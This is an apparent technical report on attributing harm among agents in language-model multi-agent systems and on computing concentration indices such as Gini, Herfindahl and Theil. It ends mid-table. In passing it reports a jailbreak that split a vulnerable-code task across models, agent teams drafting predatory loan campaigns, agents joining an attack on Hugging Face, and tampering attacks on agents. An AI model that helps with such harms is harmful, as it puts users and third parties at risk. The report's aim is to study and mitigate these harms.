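# Measuring how concentrated risk is across the agents of a multi-agent system

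## Agents, harm and shares of harm

Risk concentration measures how unevenly the agents in a multi-agent system contribute to a bad outcome. It is high when a few agents account for most of the harm, and low when all of them contribute about equally. Economists have long used such indices for incomes and market shares, but their use on AI agents is new. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) proposed what they describe as the first framework for explaining extreme events among agents that run on language models. Risk concentration across agents is one of the framework's five metrics.

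### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a goal. This is roughly the definition in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), and it covers chess programs and self-driving cars. Most current interest is in agents that run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. Developers add software that lets the model call tools, store notes and exchange messages.

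*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems isn't always clear. For measuring concentration, an agent's degree of autonomy matters less than where one agent ends and the next begins. An agent here is therefore a unit that acts in the system, usually one running copy of a model with its own role and instructions. Ten copies of the same model, each with its own role, count as ten agents.

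A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact and adapt to one another. Because software is cheap to copy, a company that has trained a model can run many instances of it, and Hammond and colleagues expect such instances to interact more and more often. Reid and colleagues describe some common layouts. In one, an orchestrator splits up a task and assigns the pieces to specialised delegates. In another, a swarm of agents works on a shared goal with no central control. In a third, each agent has a lasting job of its own, such as personnel, finance or IT support, and deals with the others only when their work overlaps. The layout affects what information each agent has. Delegates under an orchestrator generally don't see the whole task, so a delegate can contribute to a harm without any sign of it in its own instructions.

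### Harm that no single agent would have caused

Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". One of their examples is an invented retailer. A forecasting agent notices a viral trend for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. An inventory agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices will stay the same. A pricing agent, responding to the same trend, raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive, and the company is left with a warehouse full of them. Ordering more stock ahead of a surge and charging more during one are each sensible enough, but doing both at once causes the loss.

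Some experimental evidence suggests that combinations of this sort matter. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Jones and others, who combined a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few, in order to produce vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. A human adversary combined the models by sending each part of the task to the model that would do it.

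Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a more recent study, by the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS, in which harmful behaviour arose without an adversary. In one of its 12 simulated tasks, a bank wanted higher margins from new loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this would be predatory lending. A team of agents drew up a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The researchers attributed the difference to the division of labour, because agents with narrow jobs, such as working out financial projections, did not consider the whole. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

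Outside the laboratory, the standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms were very active that afternoon. Later research, as Hammond and colleagues summarise it, concluded that the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. This kind of conclusion is common for such harms, and it does not establish how much each party contributed.

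Researchers differ on whether such harms form a category of their own. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes among multi-agent risks some that are entirely absent when agents operate individually. One of the 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) regarded multi-agent systems more as a catalyst of other risks than as a risk in themselves. The distinction matters for dividing up the harm. If interaction only amplifies harm that an agent would have done anyway, some of the harm can be traced to that agent. The harm in the console case can't be traced this way, because each of the three agents would have done about zero harm alone, yet the company lost a lot of money.

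Even a harm with an obvious starting point is hard to divide among agents. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand. A procurement agent then places rush orders for the materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The forecaster made the only mistake, but the other three did all the spending and never questioned the figure. One could assign the whole loss to the forecaster or spread it over all four agents. Any procedure for dividing a harm in this way is an *attribution*, and different attributions can produce quite different shares for the same events.

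### Harm and risk

Harm is damage that has happened, while risk is damage that could happen. Reid and colleagues, in line with standard risk management, describe risk by its probability and severity. Harm and risk can be concentrated very differently. Suppose that five agents each have the same small chance of deleting a company's database on a given day. The risk is spread equally across the five, but if one of them deletes the database, that agent has done all of the harm. Measuring only that day's harm would show the highest possible concentration, even though all five agents were equally dangerous.

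The literature uses "risk" and "harm" loosely. Tang and colleagues write of "risk concentration", but they analyse simulation runs in which an extreme event had already occurred, five for each setting. Their results therefore describe how contributions to those events were divided among the agents, not how often such events occur. This report uses the neutral term *risk measure* for any number that expresses how bad the system's outcome is, such as the volatility of a market or a count of harmful actions.

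### Five agents and a harm of 100

Suppose five agents, A to E, together produce a harm of 100, and we have already decided how much of it to assign to each. The amount assigned to an agent is its *contribution*, and its *share* is that contribution divided by the sum of all contributions. Because the total here is 100, each agent's contribution is the same number as its share expressed as a percentage.

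| Agent | Contribution | Share | Running total of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 25 | 25% | 75% |
| C | 15 | 15% | 90% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 100% |

This harm could be described as the work of a few agents or of the whole system. A and B produced three quarters of it, and A's contribution is two and a half times the 20 that an equal split would give. But four of the five agents took part, and A produced no more harm than all the others put together. The description also depends on whether "a few" means a small number of agents or a small fraction of them. Two agents out of five is 40% of the population. If two agents out of a thousand had produced three quarters of the harm, hardly anyone would hesitate to call it the work of a few.

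People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a few agents caused most of the harm, because they define "a few" differently. The question has no answer until they choose a definition, such as at most two agents accounting for at least 70% of the harm. The number of participants doesn't show how the harm was divided. Infobae reported that over 90% of the 533 active agents in a 2026 incident joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could have done equal shares of the damage, or a handful could have done nearly all of it.

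*Concentration* depends only on how the contributions are distributed, not on their total. If every contribution in the table were ten times as large, the harm would be 1,000 but the shares would be the same. The index that Tang and colleagues use also stays the same when all contributions are multiplied by the same factor. Concentration can therefore fall while harm rises. If B, C, D and E all became as harmful as A, the contributions would be equal, but the harm would rise from 100 to 250. Anyone who reports a concentration figure should report the total next to it.

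### The steps of a measurement

The example began with the contributions already in place. A real measurement has to produce them, and then has to make something of the result. The steps are these:

1. Choose the risk measure. For a simulated stock market, Tang and colleagues used the variance of the errors in forecasting the market's returns. For a simulated social network they used the variance of the agents' beliefs, as a measure of polarisation.
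2. Choose what counts as an agent.
3. Divide the risk measure into contributions. Tang and colleagues gave every single action a score for its effect on the outcome and then added up the scores of each agent's actions.
4. Compute an index, which turns the list of contributions into one number. Theirs was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all contributions are equal and close to 1 when one agent out of many contributes everything.
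5. Compare the number with a benchmark. Contributions are never perfectly even, if only because some agents have worse luck than others. Five identical agents that have ten accidents between them, at random, will hardly ever have exactly two each.
6. Interpret the result, which includes deciding whether it says anything about the agents or only about the particular run.

The fourth step is the only one that is plain calculation. The others all involve a choice, and the choices can change the answer.

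*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) shows how much a concentration figure can depend on what is counted, although it measures activity, not harm. The study tested a prediction that the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores would exceed 0.7. The scores, which include taxes, refunds and bonuses, had a coefficient of 0.582, below the threshold, but a raw count of each agent's nodes at the same moment gave 0.745. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (0.41 to 0.72 for scores, 0.57 to 0.84 for nodes), so the true gap could be smaller. The top four agents held about half of the total and the top ten more than 92%, so "a few agents" could mean either group.

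The second step is less simple when the system has an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined requests and results. If a delegate is effectively a tool, there is a case for counting it as part of the orchestrator that called it. If A is an orchestrator and C and D are its delegates, merging the three changes the contributions from 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0 to 75, 25 and 0. The largest share of the harm rises from a half to three quarters, although the agents' behaviour is the same.

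On the benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that their index was often above 0.4 and took this as confirmation that a handful of critical agents generate most of the risk. They did not compare the index with the value chance alone would produce for the same number of agents, so it is hard to know how much of it reflects real differences between them.

### What the number is for

The main reason to measure concentration is to help an operator decide what to do after an accident. The operator can retrain, restrict or remove particular agents, or change the system in which all of them work. Tang and colleagues describe the first option when they give "restricting high-risk agents or behaviors" as an example of what their framework could guide. Hammond and colleagues put more weight on changing the system, particularly the infrastructure through which agents interact. One of their examples is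 the automatic circuit breaker on stock exchanges, which halts trading for everyone when prices move too sharply, regardless of who caused the movement.

In the five-agent example, removing A looks like a good start because half the harm is attributed to it. Removing A might not cut the harm by half, though, because B to E might behave differently without it. If each agent had contributed 20, removing any one of them would look much less worthwhile, and the operator would do better to examine what the five have in common.

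The other reason is blame. Hammond and colleagues point out that even when it is clear which person or company answers for each agent, it can be unclear how to divide responsibility for a harm among several agents. They suggest that the existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help. It lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties, so the victim doesn't have to work out the shares, but the parties still do. If A to E had five different owners, A's owner could end up paying for the whole 100, and would then have reason to check how the figure of 50 was calculated.

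## Dividing a harm among the agents that produced it

A concentration index can be no more reliable than the contributions used to calculate it. If an investigator guessed that agent A caused 50 of a harm of 100, an index calculated from that 50 still depends on a guess. Most attributions rest on a counterfactual. The investigator works out what the risk measure would have been if certain agents had behaved differently, and assigns the change to those agents. But an agent's effect usually depends on what the other agents are doing, so there are many possible changes to choose from.

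### The risk when only some agents act as they did

Game theorists have long studied this problem, mostly to divide the profits of cooperation, and their notation also works for harm. Let N be the set of all n agents and S any subset of them. Then v(S) is the value of the risk measure when the agents in S act as they did and the rest follow their baseline behaviour, which is whatever the investigator assumes they would have done instead. So v(N) is the risk in the real run, and v(∅) is the risk if every agent had followed its baseline. The amount to divide is v(N) − v(∅).

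Only v(N) comes from observation. Every other value requires a new run, or a guess at its result, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. Three agents form 8 groups, ten form 1,024, and twenty form about a million.

Suppose a system has three agents, A, B and C, and a harm of 100 occurs if C acts with A or B. For example, C might be able to make payments from a company's account but need a false invoice, which either A or B can produce. A second copy of the invoice doesn't change the harm. If each agent's baseline is to do nothing, v(S) is 100 for the groups AC, BC and ABC, and 0 for the other five.

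### Leave-one-out

The simplest attribution takes out one agent at a time:

> Leave-one-out contribution of agent i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing one agent at a time takes only n + 1 runs for n agents, including the original. Without A, B still supplies an invoice and the company still loses 100, so A's contribution is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C, nobody pays, so C's contribution is 100. The Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared shares) is therefore 1, its maximum. This makes C appear solely responsible for the loss, even though C could not have caused it without an invoice from A or B.

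### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine that all the agents start on their baseline behaviour and then switch, one at a time and in random order, to what they really did. Each switch changes the risk measure by some amount, and that amount goes to the agent that has just switched. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. With three agents there are six:

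| Order of switching | Agent whose switch brings about the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the harm in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 16.7 for A, 16.7 for B and 66.7 for C. The Herfindahl index is 0.5, half its previous value for the same events.

The general formula avoids listing the orders. For agent i, the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i:

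> Shapley value of i = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S switch before i does.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Tang and colleagues list as efficiency, symmetry, nullity and linearity. Efficiency means that the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry means that two agents get the same contribution if they would change the risk by the same amount in every group. Nullity means that an agent gets zero if it doesn't change the risk in any group. Linearity means that when the risk measure is a sum, such as money stolen plus the cost of downtime, dividing each part separately and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing the total.

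Leave-one-out satisfies the last three axioms but not efficiency. All four axioms concern only the effects of the agents' actions. Symmetry therefore gives A and B equal contributions even if A forged the invoice knowingly and B was tricked into it, so apportioning blame requires more than a Shapley value.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) objects to averaging over every order, because the same group of agents can have different effects depending on the order in which they work and who reads whose output. An investigator therefore can't assign a risk to a group without also specifying how the work would have flowed between its members.

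The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is similar to the Shapley value but averages an agent's effect over all groups of other agents, weighting each group equally, instead of over all orders. In the invoice example it gives 25, 25 and 75, which add up to 125. Converting these to shares gives a Herfindahl index of 0.44. Two related methods, the Aumann-Shapley value and the Euler allocation that banks use, suit contributors that can be scaled up or down gradually.

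### Redundant agents and jointly necessary agents

Leave-one-out goes wrong in the invoice example because A and B can each do the other's part. Two purer cases show how large the error can be: one where any one of the three agents is enough to cause the harm, and one where the harm needs all three.

| A harm of 100 occurs if | Leave-one-out (A, B, C) | Shapley (A, B, C) | Banzhaf (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
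| C acts together with A or B | 0, 0, 100 | 16.7, 16.7, 66.7 | 25, 25, 75 |
| at least one agent acts | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 25, 25, 25 |
| all three agents act | 100, 100, 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 25, 25, 25 |

When any one agent is enough to cause the harm, leave-one-out gives every agent a contribution of zero, so shares can't be computed without dividing zero by zero. When all three are necessary, it assigns the whole harm to each of them. The shares are then a third each, so a concentration index would look reasonable, but anyone who read the contributions as amounts of damage would think the harm was 300 instead of 100.

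If the leave-one-out contributions total less than the harm, some agents are redundant. If they total more, some agents depend on each other to produce it. The invoice example contains both effects, but they cancel out, so the total is exactly 100.

The Shapley value does not distinguish the two pure cases, because it gives every agent 33.3 in both. The difference matters to an operator, since removing one of three redundant agents prevents none of the harm, while removing one of three jointly necessary agents prevents all of it. Leave-one-out is the right tool for deciding whether to remove a particular agent, but a poor one for producing the shares that a concentration index needs.

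### Estimating Shapley values by sampling orders

Computing exact Shapley values means evaluating v(S) for all 2ⁿ groups. For larger systems investigators sample random orders instead:

1. Put every agent on its baseline behaviour and record the risk measure.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Switch the first agent in the order to what it really did, run the system again and record the new risk measure. The change goes to that agent.
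4. Do the same for the second agent, leaving the first one switched, and carry on until all of them have switched.
5. Draw a new order and repeat, M times in all.
6. Average each agent's changes over the M orders.

This takes about M × n runs for M orders of n agents, which isn't always fewer than the exact calculation needs. With ten agents and 1,000 orders, it takes 10,000 runs, nearly ten times as many as the exact calculation, unless the investigator stores results and reuses them when the same group comes up again. With twenty agents and the same number of orders, it takes 20,000 runs instead of about a million.

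Tang and colleagues checked the accuracy of sampling on simulations with four agents and five time steps, treating each of the twenty actions as a separate player. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact values, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. With a sample size of 10, the similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and the simulation. With a sample size of 1,000, it was at least 0.99 in every case, and they used that size in the rest of their work. This is good evidence that sampling estimates the large contributions accurately, but weaker evidence for the small ones, which hardly affect a cosine similarity.

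Using too few orders also tends to inflate the concentration figure, so the harm seems to come from fewer agents than it did. In the invoice example, a single order always assigns the whole harm to one agent, which makes the Herfindahl index 1. Whenever one switch in each order brings about the whole harm, the expected index after M orders is H + (1 − H)/M, where H is the true value. If H is 0.5, the expected index is 0.55 after ten orders and 0.5005 after a thousand.

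Summing the scores of individual actions, as Tang and colleagues did, can also give a different answer from treating the agents themselves as the players. Suppose a harm of 90 occurs only if A takes two actions and B takes one. Each action gets 30, so A gets 60 and B gets 30. If the agents are the players, both are equally necessary and get 45 each. Summing over actions can therefore assign an agent a larger share of the harm because it does its part in several small steps.

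Leave-one-out still takes far less computation. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared it with methods that evaluate many groups of agents, and found that it identified the most important agents about as well with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. This supports using it to find a bottleneck. But a concentration index depends on every agent's contribution, and leave-one-out can get the top agent right and the rest badly wrong, as it does with A and B.

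### Working from a single log

Jiang and colleagues avoid re-running the system altogether. In their method a language model starts from the parts of the final output that affect its score, and traces each part back through the log to the agents that produced, passed on or changed the content. From this it works out which sets of agents would have been enough to produce that part. The rest is algebra. In the invoice example the result of the tracing would be "C and (A or B)", which in arithmetic is

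> AC + BC − ABC

where each letter is 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. The subtraction prevents double counting when all three act. Each term is then split equally among the agents in it. With a harm of 100, the term AC gives 50 each to A and C, BC gives 50 each to B and C, and −ABC takes 33.3 from each of the three. The totals are 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7, exactly as with the six orders.

A clean-up step removes agents that weren't needed to produce the output. In one example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer. Since E could work directly from B's version, the step removes C, and B and E each get half the credit.

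They confirm what the table above suggests about redundancy. If two agents supply equivalent critical inputs, removing either one leaves the other to reconstruct the result, so removal-based methods underestimate both. They also compared their method's rankings with those from exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Their method scored 0.81 and leave-one-out scored 0.58. Their method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 55 for leave-one-out and 96 for the exact calculation.

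This was an easy test because the three agents worked independently. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues inspected the cases with large errors, one recurring cause was that the language model had missed an alternative route to the same output. Leave-one-out also fails when there is this kind of redundancy. If the model overlooked B's invoice, A and C would get 50 each and B nothing. Another recurring error was getting the sign wrong on items that lowered the score. The experiment measured contributions to good answers, but applying the method to harms would mainly involve such items.

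### What the agents would have done instead

Every v(S) depends on the baseline behaviour assumed for the agents outside S, and no choice of baseline is neutral. Suppose one agent writes faulty code, a second agent reviews and approves it, and the fault does damage of 100. If the baseline is to do nothing, the code would have gone out without the reviewer, so the coder's contribution is 100, the reviewer's is 0, and the Herfindahl index is 1. If the baseline is competent work, a competent coder would not have made the mistake and a competent reviewer would have caught it. Both failures were therefore necessary for the damage, so each agent gets 50 and the index is 0.5.

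The first baseline misses omissions. The second includes a judgement about what each agent ought to have done, so it is useful for assigning blame but doesn't measure cause and effect alone. Tang and colleagues used the second kind, replacing the actions they removed with ones that experts had marked as safe. The contributions they calculated therefore measure departures from what those experts considered safe, and a different panel could produce different results.

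Deleting an agent causes a further problem, because some systems can't run without their orchestrator. Lu and colleagues note that researchers commonly give such a broken system a score of zero, which can confuse an agent's work on the task with its role in keeping the system running. A system that doesn't run also does no harm, so leave-one-out would assign the entire harm to the orchestrator, even if it had behaved sensibly. For this reason they define an attribution partly by a reference state for each agent, which might be absence, a different underlying model or a better prompt.

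The result also depends on how the agents in S behave. Tang and colleagues replayed these agents' recorded actions exactly, while Lu and colleagues let them run afresh and respond to the new situation. In the factory from the previous section, three agents spent money because a forecasting agent had misread a chart. Suppose that each of the three wasted 30, acting directly on the forecast, and that each one's baseline is to spend nothing. If we correct the forecast but replay the other agents' actions, the three still spend the money, so the forecaster's contribution is 0 and the others' are 30 each. If the others can respond to the corrected forecast, the loss disappears, and the Shapley values are 45 for the forecaster and 15 for each of the others. The Herfindahl index is one third in both cases, so two investigators could agree on the concentration while disagreeing about whether the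 forecaster did half the damage or none.

### Naming one guilty agent

Developers debugging a system often skip the counterfactual runs and use failure tracing, in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this method, Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours deciding which agent was responsible in each log and at which step it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

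The Who&When rule amounts to leave-one-out with a tie-break. When a failure required mistakes by all three agents, leave-one-out assigns the whole failure to each of them, whereas Who&When assigns it to whichever went wrong first. One agent gets a share of 1 and the others get 0, so the Herfindahl index is 1 for every log. Because this result follows from the annotation rule, it isn't evidence that single agents cause failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several agents made mistakes in many of the logs, and that judging which mistake was the most severe can be subjective. The annotators were unsure about 15 to 30% of their decisions.

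Accuracy was poor at first. In 2025 the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method, the best for finding the step, was right 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent score is more lenient. An agent usually acts several times in a log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

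The best overall result in 2026 seems to be from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), with 72.3% accuracy for agents and 50.0% for steps. These figures are almost certainly for Who&When, since 133 and 92 of its 184 logs give those percentages. Other methods do better on part of the benchmark. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reached 74.1% for agents on the 58 logs from a hand-built system, but only 32.8% for steps. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reached 54.0% for steps on the 126 logs from automatically generated systems.

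These scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the underlying language model. *FALAT* (2026) reports 73.0% for agents on the hand-built system, but the same method scored 48.3% when Guo and colleagues adapted it to the model they were using.

They also tested their method on a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, in which researchers planted the errors that cause the failures. It identified the right agent in 84.0% of logs from one type of system, but in only 59.2% and 65.4% of logs from two others. Planting an error makes the right answer more certain than a panel of annotators can. It also guarantees that each failure has a single culprit, so the benchmark can't show how often real failures have one.

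Counting how often each agent is blamed across many failures can make failure tracing more useful for measuring concentration. Zhang and colleagues did this for the hand-built system. All three of their methods agreed with the annotators about which agent was most often responsible, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. The counts are less reliable for measuring how concentrated the failures are. Suppose one of five agents causes every failure, and a tracer identifies it 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four. The Herfindahl index of the counts is then 0.51 instead of 1. A tracer that is biased toward one agent can instead overstate the concentration.

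Sometimes no agent is to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises checking the test and the environment first, since a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look like a mistake. It also recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes. A benchmark that scores every answer against one named agent doesn't reward a tracer for that verdict.

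A language model can also grade every agent instead of naming one as responsible. In *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026), the model compares several runs of the same task and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1. The credits seem informative, because using them to improve the agents' prompts raised accuracy on a programming benchmark to 41.9%, compared with 23.0% for the best competing method. But they don't have to add up to the system's score, so one can't treat them as shares of a harm.

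Grading and naming both have the weakness that the model doesn't observe the counterfactual. Lu and colleagues asked language models to predict how a team would do on a planning task without certain agents, and then ran the reduced teams. The predictions for individual tasks were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success where the team failed.

### The potential to spread harm

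An agent that contributed nothing to a past harm may still be the one whose next mistake would do the most damage. Jiang and colleagues found such agents when they inserted errors into working systems. Some agents supplied little of the final output's content but had enough control over the process that their errors could make the whole system fail.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measured this potential directly. They built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents, tampered with one of them, and compared each run with a clean run of the same request. For every agent they scored how far its output deviated from the clean run. They call the deviation of the targeted agent local harm and the deviation of all participating agents global harm. Harm amplification is the second divided by the first:

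> Harm amplification = global harm / local harm

Without any defences, the ratio was 3.4 when the attack targeted the financial analyst, 3.7 for customer service and 4.6 for risk assessment. The reciprocal of the ratio is the targeted agent's share of the total deviation, which was 22 to 29%, so more than 70% of the deviation appeared in agents that were not targeted. Rahman and colleagues attribute the risk assessor's higher ratio to other agents treating its output as evidence.

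An attribution of the same runs, with "not tampered with" as the baseline, would assign the entire contribution to the targeted agent, because only its behaviour changes between the two runs. The Herfindahl index would then be 1. HARP's figures instead describe where the effects of a fault appear, which in these runs was across the system.

The ratio falls almost automatically when more agents are targeted, because their deviations move into the denominator. It averaged about 1.5 when several agents were targeted at once. Nor does it show how much damage was done, since Rahman and colleagues found the greatest impact on final outcomes in a group of scenarios where the ratio was also only about 1.5.

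Deviation also differs from harm. If another agent notices something odd and blocks a payment that it approved in the clean run, its score goes up even though it has prevented a loss. The single-agent results also cover only three of the seven agents, each with a different kind of fault. To find out how concentrated the potential for harm is, one would have to give all seven agents comparable faults in turn and measure the money lost instead of the change in their outputs.

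## The concentration indices and how to compute them

Computing a concentration index takes only a few lines of arithmetic once we know each agent's contribution. Choosing an index is harder, because the common ones can rank the same two systems differently by concentration. The formulas below assume that no contribution is negative, since several of them give meaningless results when some agents lowered the risk. The worked example uses the harm of 100 from the first section, to which agents A to E contributed 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0.

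### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequal incomes are, and it works the same way for harm. Sort the agents from the smallest contribution to the largest, then plot the fraction of the harm against the fraction of agents counted so far. For the five agents the points are:

| Agents counted | Fraction of agents | Fraction of harm |
|---|---|---|
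| E | 0.2 | 0 |
| E, D | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| E, D, C | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| E, D, C, B | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| all five | 1 | 1 |

The curve joins the points with straight lines, starting from zero. Equal contributions would give a straight diagonal, and the more unequal they are, the further the curve falls below it. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, which equals 1 minus twice the area under the curve. That area consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, with average heights of 0, 0.05, 0.175, 0.375 and 0.75. The heights add up to 1.35, so the area is 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.46.

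Another formula gives the same result without a curve:

> Gini coefficient = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n × sum of all contributions)

Here cᵢ is agent i's contribution and n is the number of agents. The ten pairs of agents differ by 25, 35, 40, 50, 10, 15, 25, 5, 15 and 10, for a total of 230. The formula counts every pair twice, so the coefficient is 460 / 1,000 = 0.46.

*Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) also gives a version that is quicker to compute by hand. It sorts the shares from largest to smallest, multiplies the share in position i by n + 1 − 2i, adds the results and divides by n. With five agents the multipliers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the sum is 2.00 + 0.50 + 0 − 0.20 − 0 = 2.30, and dividing by 5 gives 0.46. Because an agent's multiplier depends only on its rank, moving one unit of harm from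 A to B lowers the coefficient by 0.004, as does moving one from D to E.

The maximum Gini coefficient for n agents is 1 − 1/n, reached when one agent accounts for all the risk. For five agents, this is 0.8. Some analysts divide by this maximum so that the scale always runs from 0 to 1, which raises the example's value from 0.46 to 0.575. Both versions are called Gini, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. The difference between them shrinks as the number of agents grows and is negligible for five hundred.

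### Top-k shares and the Herfindahl index

The simplest index is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest contributors. In the example, the top-1 share is 50% and the top-2 share is 75%. The index is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how risk is divided among the top k agents or among the rest. If A and B had contributed 37.5 each, the top-2 share would still be 75%, even though A would no longer stand out from B.

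The Herfindahl index uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

> 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0² = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.345

If two units of harm are drawn at random with replacement, the probability that the same agent caused both is 0.345.

If n agents contributed equally, the index would be 1/n, so its reciprocal gives an effective number of agents. Here that is 1 / 0.345 = 2.9, so the harm is about as concentrated as if three agents had shared it equally.

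Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones. A's share is five times D's, but A adds 25 times as much to the index. Moving a unit of harm from A to B lowers the index by 0.0048, while moving one from D to E lowers it by only 0.0018. Both moves lower the Gini coefficient by the same amount, which is the main reason the two measures can disagree.

The Herfindahl index can also be split in two:

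> Herfindahl index = 1/n + sum of (share − 1/n)²

For the five agents, the Herfindahl index is 0.2 + 0.145. The 0.2 is the value the index would have if all five shares were equal, and the 0.145 is due to the differences between the shares. A system can therefore have a high index because its agents contribute unequally or because it has few agents.

### Entropy and the Theil index

Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, here measures how uncertain one would be about which agent caused a randomly chosen unit of harm. It equals the sum of each agent's share multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. An agent with a share of zero adds nothing.

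| Agent | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.21 |

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A and B add the same amount even though A did twice as much harm.

Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, at ln(n), or 1.61 for five agents. Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, 1.21 / 1.61 = 0.75, which ecologists call Shannon's equitability (*Diversity in Biology*, 2019). Normalised entropy is higher when the harm is more spread out, the reverse of the other indices. Entropy also has an effective number, which is e raised to the entropy. In the example it is 3.3, slightly more than the effective number from the Herfindahl index.

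The Theil index is the gap between the maximum entropy and the actual entropy:

> Theil index = ln(n) − entropy = 1.61 − 1.21 = 0.40

The Theil index is 0 when all agents contribute equally and ln(n) when one agent contributes everything. Its main advantage is that it can be split exactly into inequality between groups of agents and inequality within them, which is generally not possible with the Gini coefficient.

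Suppose A and B run on one model, and C, D and E on another. The first model has 40% of the agents and 75% of the harm, while the second has 60% of the agents and 25% of the harm. The part of the index that lies between the models is

> 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.40) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.60) = 0.47 − 0.22 = 0.25

The rest is the sum of the separate Theil indices for the agents on each model, each weighted by that model's share of the harm: 0.75 × 0.057 + 0.25 × 0.426 = 0.15. About five eighths of the inequality therefore lies between the two models, so an operator has some reason to look at the model that A and B share before A alone.

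### Hill numbers

The effective numbers 2.9 and 3.3 belong to one family, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973 to measure the diversity of species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, points out that economists have used the reciprocals of Hill numbers to measure how concentrated an industry is. The Hill number of order q is

> D_q = (sum of shareᵢ^q over all agents with a non-zero share)^(1/(1 − q))

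The formula doesn't work at q = 1, where one takes the limit instead. The orders that matter most are these:

| Order q | What the Hill number is | Value for the five agents |
|---|---|---|
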